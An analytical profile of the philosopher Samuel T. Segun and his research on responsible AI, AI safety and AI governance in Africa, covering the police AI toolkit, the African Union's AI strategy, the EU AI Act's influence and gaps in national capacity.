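# Samuel T. Segun on responsible AI and AI governance in Africa

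## Segun's career, collaborators and main writings on AI in Africa

Samuel T. Segun is a philosopher and AI ethics researcher who studies how African countries use and regulate artificial intelligence. He is a Senior Researcher at the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation in Cape Town, and has written on machine ethics, police use of AI and, more recently, AI safety. He holds that AI systems and AI laws from elsewhere fit African societies poorly, that African governments have published more plans for AI than they can carry out, and that the continent needs its own AI safety programme.

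He developed the first of these views mostly in articles he wrote alone. The other two come mainly from reports with several authors, in one case twenty-five, so those reports are weaker evidence of Segun's own priorities.

### The terms

Responsible AI is the practice of building, using and overseeing AI so that it respects people's rights and someone is accountable for any harm it causes. A hospital may use diagnostic software that works well for nearly everyone, but the hospital is not practising responsible AI if the patients the software doesn't work for have nobody to complain to.

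AI governance is a wider term than responsible AI. It covers all the means by which governments, companies and other bodies steer the technology, such as statutes, technical standards, purchasing rules and a company's internal reviews. Governance need not be responsible, since it also includes a state's clear, detailed rules for using AI to spy on its citizens.

The term "AI safety" is harder to define because people use it differently. Many researchers at the large AI companies use it to mean keeping very capable systems under human control. Segun's policy work uses it to mean studying and preventing the social and technical threats AI poses to people and the environment. The University of Cape Town's announcement of a talk he gave in June 2025, *The Pursuit of AI Safety in Africa* (2025), covers malicious use, malfunction and the "broader systemic consequences" of using AI across the continent.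 His employer, the Global Center on AI Governance, also distinguishes safety from security. In its *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026), AI safety includes technical work to make systems reliable, while AI security means protecting systems against malicious threats. So cloning a minister's voice to commit fraud is a safety problem in Segun's sense, and breaking into a hospital's AI system to corrupt it is a security problem, though many real cases will be both.

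Strategies, policies and laws differ in what happens when someone ignores them. A national AI strategy is a government's published plan for developing and overseeing AI, usually without the force of law. If the government misses every target in it, citizens generally have no claim in court. A policy is a decision about how the government will act, for example an instruction that no ministry may buy facial recognition software before assessing the risks. Such an instruction can bind officials through their chain of command and their budgets, but a minister can often change it without a vote in parliament, and private companies may fall outside it. A law binds everyone within its scope, and courts enforce it. Someone whom the police wrongly arrest after a false facial match may be able to sue under a law. Under a strategy they can write a letter. (Titles are a poor guide here, since governments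 also publish plans under the name of "policy".)

The Continental AI Strategy, which the African Union published in 2024 for its 55 member states, is a strategy in this sense, so each government still has to decide what to do with it at home. Most African rule-making on AI has taken a similar form. Yilma and Wodajo (2026), in *Strategy as governance*, find that African policymakers have responded to AI mainly by adopting national and continental policy instruments, which heavily emphasize the technology's opportunities. Data protection law, where a country has it, still applies to AI systems that process personal data, as it does to any other software. The Center also works on data protection, and in July 2025 it published a training playbook for data protection authorities, piloted with South Africa's Information Regulator.

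### From philosophy of mind to AI policy

Segun earned his bachelor's and master's degrees at the University of Calabar in Nigeria. He then earned a doctorate in computational and AI ethics at the University of Johannesburg, which gave him a fellowship for the research in 2018. He also has an MBA from the University of the People. He was already interested in public accountability in 2013, when he received a youth integrity fellowship from the UN Development Programme and the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International.

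His first book was on the philosophy of mind. The Global Center on AI Governance credits him as author of *New Conversations on the Problems of Identity, Consciousness and Mind* (2019) and editor of *Conversations on African Philosophy of Mind, Consciousness and Artificial Intelligence* (2023). By then he had turned to applied questions. In 2021 Stellenbosch University's School for Data Science and Computational Thinking appointed him as a postdoctoral fellow, and he led research there on computational and data ethics. He also edited *Selected Issues in the Ethics of AI* (2022).

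Besides these books, the Global Center on AI Governance lists another edited title, *AI, Ethics and Policy Governance in Africa* (2024), which is probably a set of journal articles. According to the Center's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), it ran a conference track of almost the same name in London in July 2024, and *Data & Policy*, a Cambridge University Press journal, published nine papers from the partnership that December.

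The Center dates from early 2024, and Segun was still a Senior Researcher there when it issued its 2025/2026 annual report. He edits *The Algorithmic Review*, the Center's online publication for general readers, which ran eight articles in that reporting year. He is also a research fellow in the AI ethics group of the Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research at the University of Pretoria, and an honorary senior lecturer at the University of Cape Town, where he teaches on a short course in AI ethics and policy.

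Much of his other work has been for the United Nations, on crime and security. In mid-2025 he was a consultant to the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism on AI and the prevention of violent extremism. Before then, he had reviewed guidelines from the UN's disarmament research institute on writing national strategies for AI in defence, and had completed a consultancy at UNICRI, the UN's research institute on crime and justice. The main product of that consultancy is a toolkit for police.

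### The toolkit for police forces

UNICRI and INTERPOL, the international police organisation, built the *Toolkit for Responsible AI Innovation in Law Enforcement*, a set of guides, questionnaires and worksheets, with European Union money. It is for police forces worldwide that are "interested in, exploring or already using AI" (INTERPOL factsheet, *Toolkit for Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation in Law Enforcement*, 2023). UNICRI also expects companies, academics and civil society groups to find it useful. The two organisations released the toolkit in Singapore on 8 June 2023 and revised it early the next year, adding case studies and fuller advice on how a force can write its own AI strategy (INTERPOL, *Revised toolkit empowers law enforcement with responsible AI practices*, 2024).

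A police force that follows the toolkit starts with three guidance documents: an introduction to responsible AI, a set of principles based on human rights law, ethics and standards of good policing, and a roadmap for the organisation. It then completes two questionnaires, one on its readiness for AI and one on risk, and uses a workbook to put the principles into practice. DataEthics.eu's *New Toolkit for Responsible AI Innovation* describes the guidance as covering the whole life of a system, from the first decision through design, procurement and deployment to monitoring and evaluation. A force that wanted face-matching software would therefore examine its own readiness and the likely harms before signing a contract, and would keep checking the system once officers were using it.

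All of this is guidance, so a police chief can ignore it without breaking the law. INTERPOL states in its *Artificial Intelligence Toolkit* that it "embraces and encourages" the use of AI in law enforcement, provided that the use is responsible. Critics who think the police should not have facial recognition at all will feel that this concedes the main point, although a force could in principle work through the risk questionnaire and decide not to buy the technology.

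Thousands of officers and dozens of police chiefs have trained with INTERPOL and UNICRI's material, according to Northeastern Global News' *Law enforcement is learning how to use AI more ethically*. That is encouraging, but the number of forces that then turned down an AI system or changed how they used one would be more interesting.

Segun's biography describes him as "leading the development" of the toolkit. UNICRI credits its own AI centre and INTERPOL's innovation centre, helped by a core group of experts dating from November 2020, and Northeastern's article singles out another contributor, the ethicist Cansu Canca. These accounts can all be true, but it would be a mistake to quote the toolkit as a statement of Segun's personal views.

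### The Center, its funders and the African Union strategy

Rachel Adams and Fola Adeleke founded the Global Center on AI Governance, which had a team of 13 by 2026. Its two flagship projects are the African Observatory on Responsible AI and the Global Index on Responsible AI. The Observatory does research, teaches short courses and advises governments. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, appointed the Observatory's team to assess how ready nine southern and eastern African countries were for ethical AI. The Index surveys what 138 countries, 41 of them African, do in 19 areas of responsible AI. The Center published the first edition in June 2024 and scheduled the second for July 2026.

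The International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a Canadian public body that supports research in developing countries, and the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office fund both projects. They also pay for an AI safety hub that the Center runs with the University of Cape Town. Other money comes from the Gates Foundation, the philanthropic organisation Luminate, Germany's development agency GIZ and the South African government.

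The Center's clients also include technology companies. Meta commissioned *The State of AI in Africa*, a 2025 study that the Center lists among Segun's featured work, and Google commissioned a series of projects on data protection and AI regulation. Meta's director of privacy and data policy for Africa, the Middle East and Turkey sits on the Center's international advisory board. These ties do not show that a funder shaped any finding, but they are a reason for more scepticism when the Center writes about the duties of Meta or Google, or recommends the kind of programme that its funders support and its own staff would run.

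The Center has closer ties to the African Union's Continental AI Strategy, which its own staff helped draft and it later assessed. Adams was a co-lead drafter, a role that the World Economic Forum's *Rachel Adams* also records. Ayantola Alayande, a researcher at the Center and one of Segun's regular co-authors, took part in the drafting and consultation too. On 27 August 2024, the Center announced its assessment in *Africa's New AI Strategy* (2024). The assessment mixed praise with recommendations on "critical gaps" such as international partnerships and data governance. It also presented the Center's own Observatory as well placed to support the strategy's goals.

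The same overlap exists at national level. Adeleke sat on the committee that developed Nigeria's AI strategy, and he, Adams and their colleague Mark Gaffley joined the working group for South Africa's. All three also contributed to a 2025 report that examines technology policy in both countries, and Segun was one of its main authors. The Center does not name Segun among the drafters of any of these strategies. People who helped draft a strategy can assess it better because they know which compromises made a passage vague, but they also have the most reason to criticize it gently.

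As evidence of its influence, the Center reports that nine UNESCO readiness assessments cite the Global Index. The nine countries it names are the ones its own Observatory was assessing, so those citations are weak evidence of what outsiders think of the Index. Its use in Kenya's and Colombia's draft AI policies is better evidence, and so is its use by Oxford Insights, which compiles a rival index of governments' readiness for AI.

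### The main texts in order

- *Critically Engaging the Ethics of AI for a Global Audience* (2021), by Segun alone, is an article in *Ethics and Information Technology* that makes the case for an AI ethics with a worldwide reach; he published a second sole-authored article that year, *From Machine Ethics to Computational Ethics*, in *AI & Society*.
- *Are Certain African Ethical Values at Risk from AI?* (2024), by Segun alone, takes that concern to African moral thought in the journal *Data & Policy*.
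- *Emerging Technology Policies and Democracy in Africa* (March 2025), by Alayande, Segun and Leah Junck, is a report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, on internet connectivity, digital public infrastructure and AI in South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria, Ghana and Zambia.
- A 2025 post by Segun belongs to a ten-part blog series from the UN's disarmament office, which Ovink, in *Responsible Innovation in Artificial Intelligence for Peace and Security*, describes as part of an effort to make civilian AI developers aware of how others could misuse their work; the Center also lists an essay of Segun's on that theme, *The Global Security Risks of Open-Source AI Models*.
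- Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, set out a safety programme for the continent in an August white paper with 25 authors, seven of them from the Center and one from its funder IDRC.
- *Does it Matter Whose Values We Encode in AI?* (December 2025), by Segun alone, returns to the subject of his earlier articles in a short essay for the Center's website.
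- *Where AI Interventions Succeed or Fail* (January 2026) is a joint piece that the Center includes in Segun's featured work, with Matthew Smith, Crystal Haijing Huang and Sam Carter as its first three authors.
- *Mapping the Potential and Limitations of Using Generative AI Technologies* (February 2026), on whether such tools can help with social and economic problems in low- and middle-income countries, appeared in *Nature Computational Science* with Adams as first author and almost 70 authors in all, after a 2025 preprint that credits Segun as a co-author.

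Of Segun's writings, the white paper has the most institutional backing. In the Center's 2025/2026 annual report, Adams says Segun led it, and he presented it at a webinar on 9 September 2025. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) lists the other speakers as Adams, Scott Timcke of Research ICT Africa and Darlington Akogo of the company minoHealth AI. All the speakers except Akogo co-wrote the white paper.

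## Why he warns against importing foreign AI systems and laws

Segun's case against imported AI starts from the view that what people consider right depends partly on their culture. In 2021 he pointed out that AI ethics had come mostly from European and North American scholars, and argued that systems meant for the whole world should draw on a wider range of views. One of his examples was the Moral Machine experiment, a survey in which people choose whom to save in an unavoidable accident. Respondents generally preferred to save the larger group. But those in countries such as Japan, China and Saudi Arabia had a weaker preference for saving the young than Western respondents did, and Segun connected this with the respect for elders common in collectivist cultures.

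If answers to the survey vary by country, a carmaker should ask Kenyans before deciding how a self-driving car behaves in Nairobi. But the survey can't show whose answer is right, and the broad agreement about saving the larger number of people suggests that some rules can work across countries.

### Community and dignity

In *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence?* (2024), Segun makes the more contentious argument that companies adopting AI for profit endanger two values that matter in nearly all the sub-Saharan ethics he surveys.

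The first is Afro-communitarianism, the view that good relations within a community are a central moral value. Its philosophers disagree about why these relations matter. Some, such as Ifeanyi Menkiti, hold that people become fully persons through them, while Thaddeus Metz holds that they are good in themselves. Segun prefers Metz's version, partly because scholars have already applied it to law, bioethics and political philosophy. On Metz's account, an act is right if it honours people as beings who can by nature relate harmoniously. Harmonious relations combine identity, which means thinking of oneself as part of a "we" and cooperating on shared goals, with solidarity, which means caring how others fare and acting for their good.

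The second value is human dignity. Kant grounded it in the capacity to reason and choose for oneself, while Metz grounds it in the capacity to take part in communal relationships, even if only by receiving care. On Metz's view, a man with severe dementia who can no longer reason through a moral choice keeps his dignity because his family can still love and look after him.

This matters for policy because it gives individuals rights that the group cannot simply override, which answers a common worry about communitarian ethics. Segun also uses it to object to targeted advertising, in which a company collects people's private data and treats them as a means to profit. Kant would have objected to that too, so the African account often gives a different reason for a conclusion that other traditions share.

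### What an imported system adds and what it leaves out

Segun has two terms for the damage. "Negative added values" are harmful values that an AI system brings with it because its makers considered only the business problem. "Absent values" are local values and facts that a system leaves out because its makers designed it for another place.

One of Segun's examples of negative added values is software that sorts job applications. An employer with thousands of CVs buys a system that searches them for keywords matching the job description and sends a shortlist to a recruiter. Segun cites research showing that such systems can reject qualified people who lack an elite university or a well-known former employer on their CVs. He adds that the systems often ignore people with ethnic-sounding names because the training data carry a biased idea of a good candidate. The makers wanted to save recruiters'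 time and need not have intended the system to prefer Ivy League graduates.

If a bank in Lagos bought the software and it ranked every degree from Ibadan below every degree from Yale, that would also be an absent value, because the system would have no information about Nigerian universities. The two categories overlap but need different fixes. Training the software on Nigerian data could show it which local universities are good, but it might still put prestige above ability and favor a Nigerian elite instead of the American one.

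Rejecting qualified applicants because of the university they attended is recognizably wrong even without African ethics. It would harm an applicant in Ohio too, and Euronews (2025) lists CV analysis among the uses that the European Union classes as high-risk. Segun adds that the community also loses, because shutting its members out of good jobs holds back its growth.

Segun's example of absent values comes from Nigeria. In October 2020 Nigerians protested against police abuses and shared photos and videos of the abuses on Facebook. The platform's software flagged images of real abuses as false and automatically deleted them. Segun traces that software to Facebook's efforts against disinformation in the United States after the 2016 presidential election.

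The example is good evidence of harm but weaker evidence of its cause, because Segun relies on press reports and does not show what went wrong in the software. A faulty filter might also have deleted true images of an American protest. The 2025 white paper on AI safety gives his case some support. In it, Segun and colleagues report that in 2020 Meta's moderation software in the Middle East and North Africa flagged posts incorrectly 77% of the time, and that Meta also missed hate speech in Ethiopia during the Tigray war. One would expect software that lacks local context to make both kinds of error, though a fair test would need the error rate for American posts.

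### COMPAS, the police and the profit motive

Segun's most absolute objection is to COMPAS, an American tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. He cites an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that the tool wrongly rated people of African descent as more likely to reoffend than others, and his footnote points to further debate on the subject. Better data might correct this bias, but Segun also holds that courts cannot use such a tool to judge defendants at all, because it cannot tell whether someone has the capacity to relate well to others. He adds that a score based on historical data undermines forgiveness, reconciliation and restitution.

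The point about capacity seems to conflict with his own theory. If people have dignity by nature, a court doesn't need to detect it before respecting it, and COMPAS only predicts reoffending. The point about reconciliation is stronger, because a high score that keeps someone in prison can cut them off from the relationships through which they might change. However, a judge who gives a long sentence because of a long criminal record does much the same without software, so the objection also applies to much of ordinary sentencing.

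It is also in tension with his work on the UNICRI and INTERPOL police toolkit. The two positions are compatible if some uses are unacceptable and others are acceptable under conditions. Segun seems to put facial recognition in the second group. He objects that false matches can put innocent people in jail and that the software reduces a face to measurements, but he asks for criteria for its responsible use rather than a ban. He doesn't give a principle that separates it from COMPAS, though both turn a person into data and can lead to imprisonment. It is therefore unclear whether police could acceptably use risk scores for suspects.

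COMPAS is also one of the few cases where Segun clearly objects to the technology itself. He writes that the two values conflict both with companies' motives for using AI and with "the nature of AI itself", but most of his examples concern motives. Social media companies keep people scrolling because attention earns money, and technology firms pay low wages to workers in poorer countries who label data for self-driving cars. A Nigerian company with the same business model would do the same damage, while a foreign university that gave away a good tool for diagnosing malaria might do none. Segun's objection to COMPAS would still apply if a justice ministry wrote its own version without seeking a profit.

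Segun also does not think that AI and community must conflict. He suggests that Metz's theory could include care robots in the moral community, since people can show solidarity towards them. His argument is therefore against some business models and some kinds of prediction about people, and "foreign" is only a rough proxy for either.

His evidence that imported AI is already changing African values is weak. He claims that recommendation algorithms push young Africans towards individualism, but neither source he cites measured a change in values. One is a Pew survey in which Africans under 30 were more likely to go online than those over 50, and the other is a University of Utah page linking social media use to depression.

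### How widely Africans share these values

Segun draws on English-language works from western, southern and eastern Africa, leaves out Francophone ones, and warns readers not to treat "African ethics" as a single outlook. But he addresses his conclusions to policymakers across the continent, including those in Senegal and Algeria, countries whose French-language thought he did not examine.

Kinfe Yilma, a scholar at the University of Leeds, makes this point much more forcefully. In *Ethics of AI in Africa*, Yilma (2025) argues that Ubuntu, the southern African ethic often summed up as "a person is a person through others", means too many things to too many people to guide design, so a developer who wanted to respect it would not know what to change in the software. He also doubts that it is pan-African. Even in South Africa, the drafters left it out of the final constitution, and attacks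 on African migrants there suggest that its ideals are not very widely practised. When Yilma examined the AI strategies of Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda, only Benin's contained anything close to Ubuntu, and only indirectly.

Segun can reply in part that Metz's two-part account is more definite than the slogan, and that a value can be sound even if ministries ignore it when they write strategies. But he concedes the point about design. He says his article does not answer how developers could build such values into AI, and he leaves the question to future research.

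The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) describes work by Mensah and van Wynsberghe, who argue from an African feminist position that patriarchal readings of Ubuntu may reproduce marginalisation. A developer who asks village elders what the community values will learn the elders' view, which may differ from that of other members.

These criticisms weaken the idea of absent values less than the rest of the theory. To keep the Nigerian images online, Facebook needed people who knew what was happening in Lagos, but it could have done so without an agreed African theory of the person.

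### Dependence on foreign suppliers

Even a system that suits its users can leave them dependent on whoever sells it. Segun compares the conduct of large technology companies in Africa to colonial rule, using Michael Kwet's term "digital colonialism" and Abeba Birhane's "algorithmic colonization". He says the companies extract data without informed consent, exploit cheap labour and present themselves as the solution to the continent's problems. The comparison describes unequal bargaining power better than coercion. Colonial governments ruled by force, as Birhane acknowledges, whereas African governments and firms sign contracts for cloud services, sometimes because they have no better offer.

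In the white paper, Segun and colleagues liken American and Chinese expansion to a digital land grab. Huawei planned to invest $430 million in African data centres, and Alibaba offers cloud services in South Africa. Microsoft and its partner G42 announced a $1 billion digital programme for Kenya in 2024. A ministry that keeps its records on such a supplier's machines is in trouble if the supplier raises its prices, leaves the country or takes orders from its home government.

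To illustrate the last danger, the white paper cites a 2020 report accusing China of spying on the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa through cameras supplied by Huawei. The Chinese government denied it. Segun and colleagues add that Chinese law could oblige companies to hand over users' information, and say that they do not mean to single out any country. The allegation concerns cameras, so it is limited evidence about AI in particular, but even a government that doubts it can see the risk of letting another state's companies equip its meeting rooms.

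However, local ownership would not remove the danger of surveillance. According to the same white paper, the Nigerian government sought backend access to Twitter in 2022 so that it could delete posts it disliked. The government would probably have found a Nigerian company easier to pressure. Nigerian dissidents may therefore have good reason to prefer a foreign supplier, even though it worries the finance ministry.

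### Copying the EU AI Act

Segun extends the warning to laws. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems by risk: it bans a few uses outright and imposes duties on the makers and users of high-risk systems. At a University of Cape Town seminar in June 2025, some participants suggested it as a model for Africa. According to University of Cape Town's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025), Segun cautioned against transplanting such frameworks without adaptation, and said that legislation without enforcement can give an illusion of protection while the harms continue. (The wording is the university's paraphrase.)

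Copying foreign laws and weak enforcement are separate worries, because a law written without European influence also protects nobody if the regulator has no staff. Weak enforcement is a reason not to copy a law only if the copied law demands more of a regulator than a local one would. In allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026), Yilma and Grace Mutung'u argue that European laws do demand more, because they assume mature digital markets, well-funded regulators and consumers who know their rights.

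They also find that AI bills in both Kenya and Ethiopia adopt the EU's risk-based approach. Effoduh (2026), in *Decolonizing the governance of artificial intelligence in Africa*, sees a wider pattern in which the African Union's strategy and national initiatives translate foreign models with limited adaptation to local legal traditions. Still, a bill based on a foreign framework can include local provisions. Kenya's bill would have created an AI Commissioner with powers to register and audit systems, and supervised trials for startups. It would also have set prison terms of up to two years for offences that included harmful deepfakes, whereas the EU Act prescribes no prison terms.

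Kenya will not test Segun's prediction soon. Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, reported in October that a Senate committee had rejected the country's AI bill because its fines, criminal liability and compliance duties would drive out local developers. Whitehead (2026), in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, reported on 4 December that the committee wanted legislation to wait. The senators objected to the burden on a young industry, which a bill not based on European law could also have imposed.

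Whitehead (2026) reports in *Vodacom and Bowmans Call for African-Shaped, Phased Approach to AI Regulation* that the telecoms group Vodacom and the law firm Bowmans have also published a policy paper in favour of African-shaped, phased regulation. Companies and their critics can therefore both appeal to local conditions, whether they want rules that are lighter or stricter than Europe's.

There are also good reasons to borrow foreign laws. A small ministry gets a finished text, along with any guidance and court rulings that follow in Europe, for much less than it would pay to draft its own. Borrowing would also help companies that export AI to Europe. The EU AI Act covers foreign companies that sell AI in the EU, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. A Kenyan exporter therefore has to comply with it anyway, and similar rules at home would spare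 the company a second set.

African governments borrowed in the same way when they drew directly on European laws for their first data protection laws. Yilma and Mutung'u see this as a warning because many countries passed the laws but then failed to set up or fund a regulator. The warning is fair, but a neglected law can still be useful later. Ngugi notes that while Kenya's AI bill is stalled, the Data Protection Act of 2019 gives Kenyans some protection against automated decisions.

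The EU has since amended its AI Act, with changes that took effect on 27 July 2026, days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products, and explains that the EU wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines first. ECDPM's *How Africa and Europe could create global AI governance rules* reports that the postponement raised doubts about the Act's usefulness to African partners hoping to align with it. A country that had copied the 2024 text, including its dates, would now be regulating CV-sorting software under rules the EU itself has postponed. The delay suggests that Europe's own regulators and companies were not ready, which supports Segun's concern about readiness elsewhere.

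Besides the postponements, the EU also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Bans like these are much easier to borrow than a regime of audits and technical standards, because ordinary police and prosecutors can enforce them. They also address a harm to women and girls that the white paper describes in Africa.

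Governments may not always need a new AI law. *Responsible artificial intelligence in Africa* analyses the laws and policies of twelve African countries and identifies existing procedures that could be adapted to AI, including how banks manage their models. A central bank that already inspects lenders' credit models could extend those inspections to AI without waiting for parliament to choose between a European law and an African one.

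## What his research found in African AI strategies, data and computing capacity

Segun's second main claim is that African governments lack the capacity to carry out all the AI plans they have published. For example, a central bank can extend its inspections to AI only if it employs people who understand the models. The claim comes from two joint works. Alayande, Segun and Junck (2025) examined five countries in *Emerging technology policies and democracy in Africa*, and the white paper on AI safety covered the whole continent. These works give stronger evidence of missing capacity than of governments failing to carry out their AI strategies.

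### The African Union's plan

Ministers meeting in Accra adopted the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in July 2024, and the Union published it in August. Most of its 15 areas of action aim to increase the use of AI, for example in farming, health care and the civil service, or to find the data, skills and money for it. Only four deal mainly with rules or risks.

The eleventh area, on safety, provides for "technical standards to ensure the safety and security of AI systems". A useful standard might limit how many cases of tuberculosis an X-ray tool can miss before a hospital has to stop using it. But the five actions the African Union proposes in the safety chapter don't include writing standards. They are an expert group on peace and security, training for member states on the same subject, a centre of excellence to analyse risks, a review of national cybersecurity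 and an annual conference. The chapter covers dangers as varied as disinformation and autonomous weapons, but it defines safe and secure AI mainly as AI that is protected from intrusion and data leaks, so an X-ray tool that misses half of all tuberculosis cases could still meet the definition.

Segun and colleagues call the strategy a big step forward, but they think its success depends on whether member states can and will turn its principles into enforceable rules. They also find that it puts little emphasis on technical safety measures, such as systems for detecting misinformation. On this point they cite Grace Chege, who asked in the title of a 2024 article for the ILINA Program, an African research group, whether the strategy offered "Concrete Safety Proposals or High-tech Hype". "Hype" is a little unfair, because the strategy includes a risk centre, but the African Union gives neither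 the centre nor the conference any power to stop someone from using an unsafe system.

The African Union leaves the "ultimate and critical responsibility" to its members, and its record with them is mixed. In 2014 it adopted a ten-year strategy for science and innovation. According to Alayande and colleagues, a later review found that weak consultation and the lack of a plan for getting countries to adopt the strategy had held it back at national level. Money was also short, and outside critics pointed out that the strategy had no scheduled mid-term evaluation. The AI strategy has a mid-term review scheduled for 2027, so the African Union seems to have learned from the earlier omission.

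The first phase of the African Union's strategy, in 2025 and 2026, is for setting up governance frameworks, national strategies and funding, and the core projects don't start until 2028. Critics therefore can't fairly fault the strategy in December 2026 for having built very little. They can more fairly ask about the preparations due by the end of that year, which include an AI advisory board and the centres of excellence. Segun and colleagues report one early step, the appointment of an expert group on AI, peace, security and governance.

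### Five governments and their earlier plans

Alayande and colleagues chose South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria as three of Africa's strongest digital economies, and Ghana and Zambia as weaker ones. For each country, they reviewed the data protection and cybersecurity laws, then the policies on connectivity, AI and digital public infrastructure (shared systems such as national digital IDs), and sorted their findings into strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats.

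| Country | National AI strategy at the time of the study | Record on other technology plans |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Discussion document | Little documented progress on the 2020 plans of a presidential commission on new technologies |
| Kenya | Consultation under way | Draft 5G roadmap from 2021, no final policy |
| Nigeria | Draft from August 2024, with 120 contributors | Cloud computing targets for 2024, no published evaluation |
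| Ghana | Draft from 2022, still not adopted | No update to the 2012 broadband strategy |
| Zambia | Launched in November 2024, text not public | Regulator "yet to make meaningful progress" on AI and other new technologies |

None of the five countries had both adopted an AI strategy and made it public. The sample also leaves out all six countries that, by the African Union's count, had stand-alone AI strategies in 2024: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. A study of whether African governments carry out their AI strategies would start with those six. Mauritius published its strategy in 2018, long enough ago to check whether the government has carried it out.

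The study does document a habit of leaving technology plans unfinished or unchecked. Nigeria's 2019 cloud computing policy, for example, aimed to increase the use of cloud services by government agencies and their smaller suppliers by at least 30%. The 2024 deadline passed without a public evaluation, so people outside the government can't tell whether the policy worked. This is a reasonable, though indirect, ground for doubting that Nigeria will carry out its AI strategy.

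Alayande and colleagues find that most of these countries have little capacity to implement policy, overlapping policies, low digital literacy and poor infrastructure. Nigeria, for example, had an installed electricity capacity of 12,500 megawatts but supplied about 4,000 on average to more than 220 million people. An AI data centre drawing 1,000 megawatts would take a quarter of that supply.

Better infrastructure doesn't guarantee more internet users. In Zambia, 4G networks reach about 83% of the population, but the regulator found that only 14.3% of adults actively use the internet. Expanding coverage will do little for people who can't afford a smartphone or have never learned to use one.

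The evidence of overlapping policies is less convincing. In Ghana, a data centre company has to follow about ten laws and codes besides the rules for data centres, but these include the fire and building codes, which would apply almost anywhere. The more serious complaint is that some of Ghana's regulations don't make clear which regulator is responsible for what.

Weak enforcement is not always due to a lack of capacity. The same study describes how Kenya's government used its cybercrime law in 2021 against an activist over satirical artwork of the president. A government able to do that could probably also pursue a few lenders who misuse their customers' data.

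Since the study, Kenya has introduced an AI strategy for 2025–2030, which Qubit Hub's *Ethical AI Governance for African Policymakers* lists among its references, but the country's AI bill has stalled in the Senate. South Africa had already gone a little further than the study suggests. In 2024 it published a policy framework for comment, with a provisional section on safety and security.

The Global Center on AI Governance's *African countries are racing to create AI strategies*, an article about the study, reports that at least eight countries had adopted national AI strategies in seven years and that five more had a draft or were working on one. "Racing" is a strong word, since the African Union has 55 members. Most African governments had no AI strategy to carry out when the article appeared, so Segun's claim fits the more active governments best.

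### Whether a strategy can govern

Other specialists also complain about strategies. Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* summarises a roundtable on safe AI where participants discussed the need for "actual AI policies (not just strategies)". This distinction assumes that governing starts only after the strategy stage.

Yilma and Wodajo's *Strategy as governance* (2026) instead treats strategies as the main way that African governments currently govern AI. This view has some merit, because a strategy can show officials which projects their minister will approve and donors what to fund, without involving a court. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute also sees the African Union's strategy as a guide for national policy. Policy documents can even delay laws. The Kenyan senators who want AI legislation to wait are asking for a national policy first.

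But if strategies do guide what governments do, their emphasis on opportunities matters a great deal. If a health ministry with few staff carried out only the chapters on adoption, its hospitals would have more AI and nobody new to check it. Patients might then be worse off than if the ministry had ignored the strategy entirely.

Budgets would be better evidence than strategies of what a government is doing about AI. The African Union wants its members to report their budgets, funding and targets when they evaluate their national strategies. Those reports would show whether a country that promises safe AI funds any safety testing.

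### What the Global Index found on safety

The white paper cites the Center's own Global Index on Responsible AI, in which 11 of the 41 African countries covered (26.8%) showed some activity on AI safety, accuracy and reliability. Researchers looked for three kinds of evidence: government frameworks, government actions, and work by others, such as universities and civil society groups. A country counted if it had at least one kind, and only Kenya had all three.

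Segun and colleagues describe this in their abstract as the share of states with "concrete activity", which is too generous, because a country could qualify through a university project that its government knew nothing about. Even for Kenya, the evidence of government activity is thin. The white paper cites a passage in the country's digital masterplan that calls for a future AI plan to ensure systems are safe, which is not very concrete.

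The figure could also be too low. The researchers found no evidence for the other 30 countries, and how much that proves depends on what they were looking for. If they can't find a national AI strategy, there probably isn't one, since governments usually want people to read their strategies (Zambia's is an exception). But a search of public documents will probably miss a central bank that quietly tests the credit models of the lenders it supervises.

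Some laws are also relevant even though they don't mention AI safety. By the white paper's count, 36 African countries have data protection laws and 39 have laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime. The data protection laws of Kenya and Zambia limit decisions that computers make about people without human involvement. A Kenyan denied a loan because of a faulty algorithm may therefore get more help from the Data Protection Act than from the masterplan.

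Africa had the lowest average score in this area, so the gap is probably real even if the exact percentage is unreliable. But the data cover only November 2021 to November 2023, so they exclude South Africa's 2024 framework, and the 26.8% figure is three years out of date.

The overall scores need similar care. South Africa came first in Africa with 27.61 out of 100, but that rank largely reflects work outside government, for which it scored 68.53. It scored only 3.26 for government frameworks, while Kenya scored 8.67 for those and came ninth overall.

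### Why foreign data fail locally

An AI model learns patterns from examples, and a pattern that holds in one country can fail in another. Suppose a lender trains a credit model on people with salaries and bank accounts. The model may learn to treat a missing payslip as a sign of risk and reject a market trader in Accra who has repaid every informal loan she took. Segun and colleagues cite a 2024 article in which Salami raises the concern that AI credit scoring could entrench financial exclusion if it doesn't account for informal economic practices.

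Most of the figures Segun and colleagues cite on AI bias come from outside Africa. The best known are from a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The error rate was 0.8% for light-skinned men and 34.7% for dark-skinned women. Segun and colleagues acknowledge that the software did not come from Africa. The results are also eight years old, so they illustrate the problem but are of limited use to someone buying current products. For southern Africa, the white paper cites research warning that AI tools for maternal health could repeat biases because their data don't reflect local practices and knowledge. It gives no error rates from African clinics, which a health ministry would need most.

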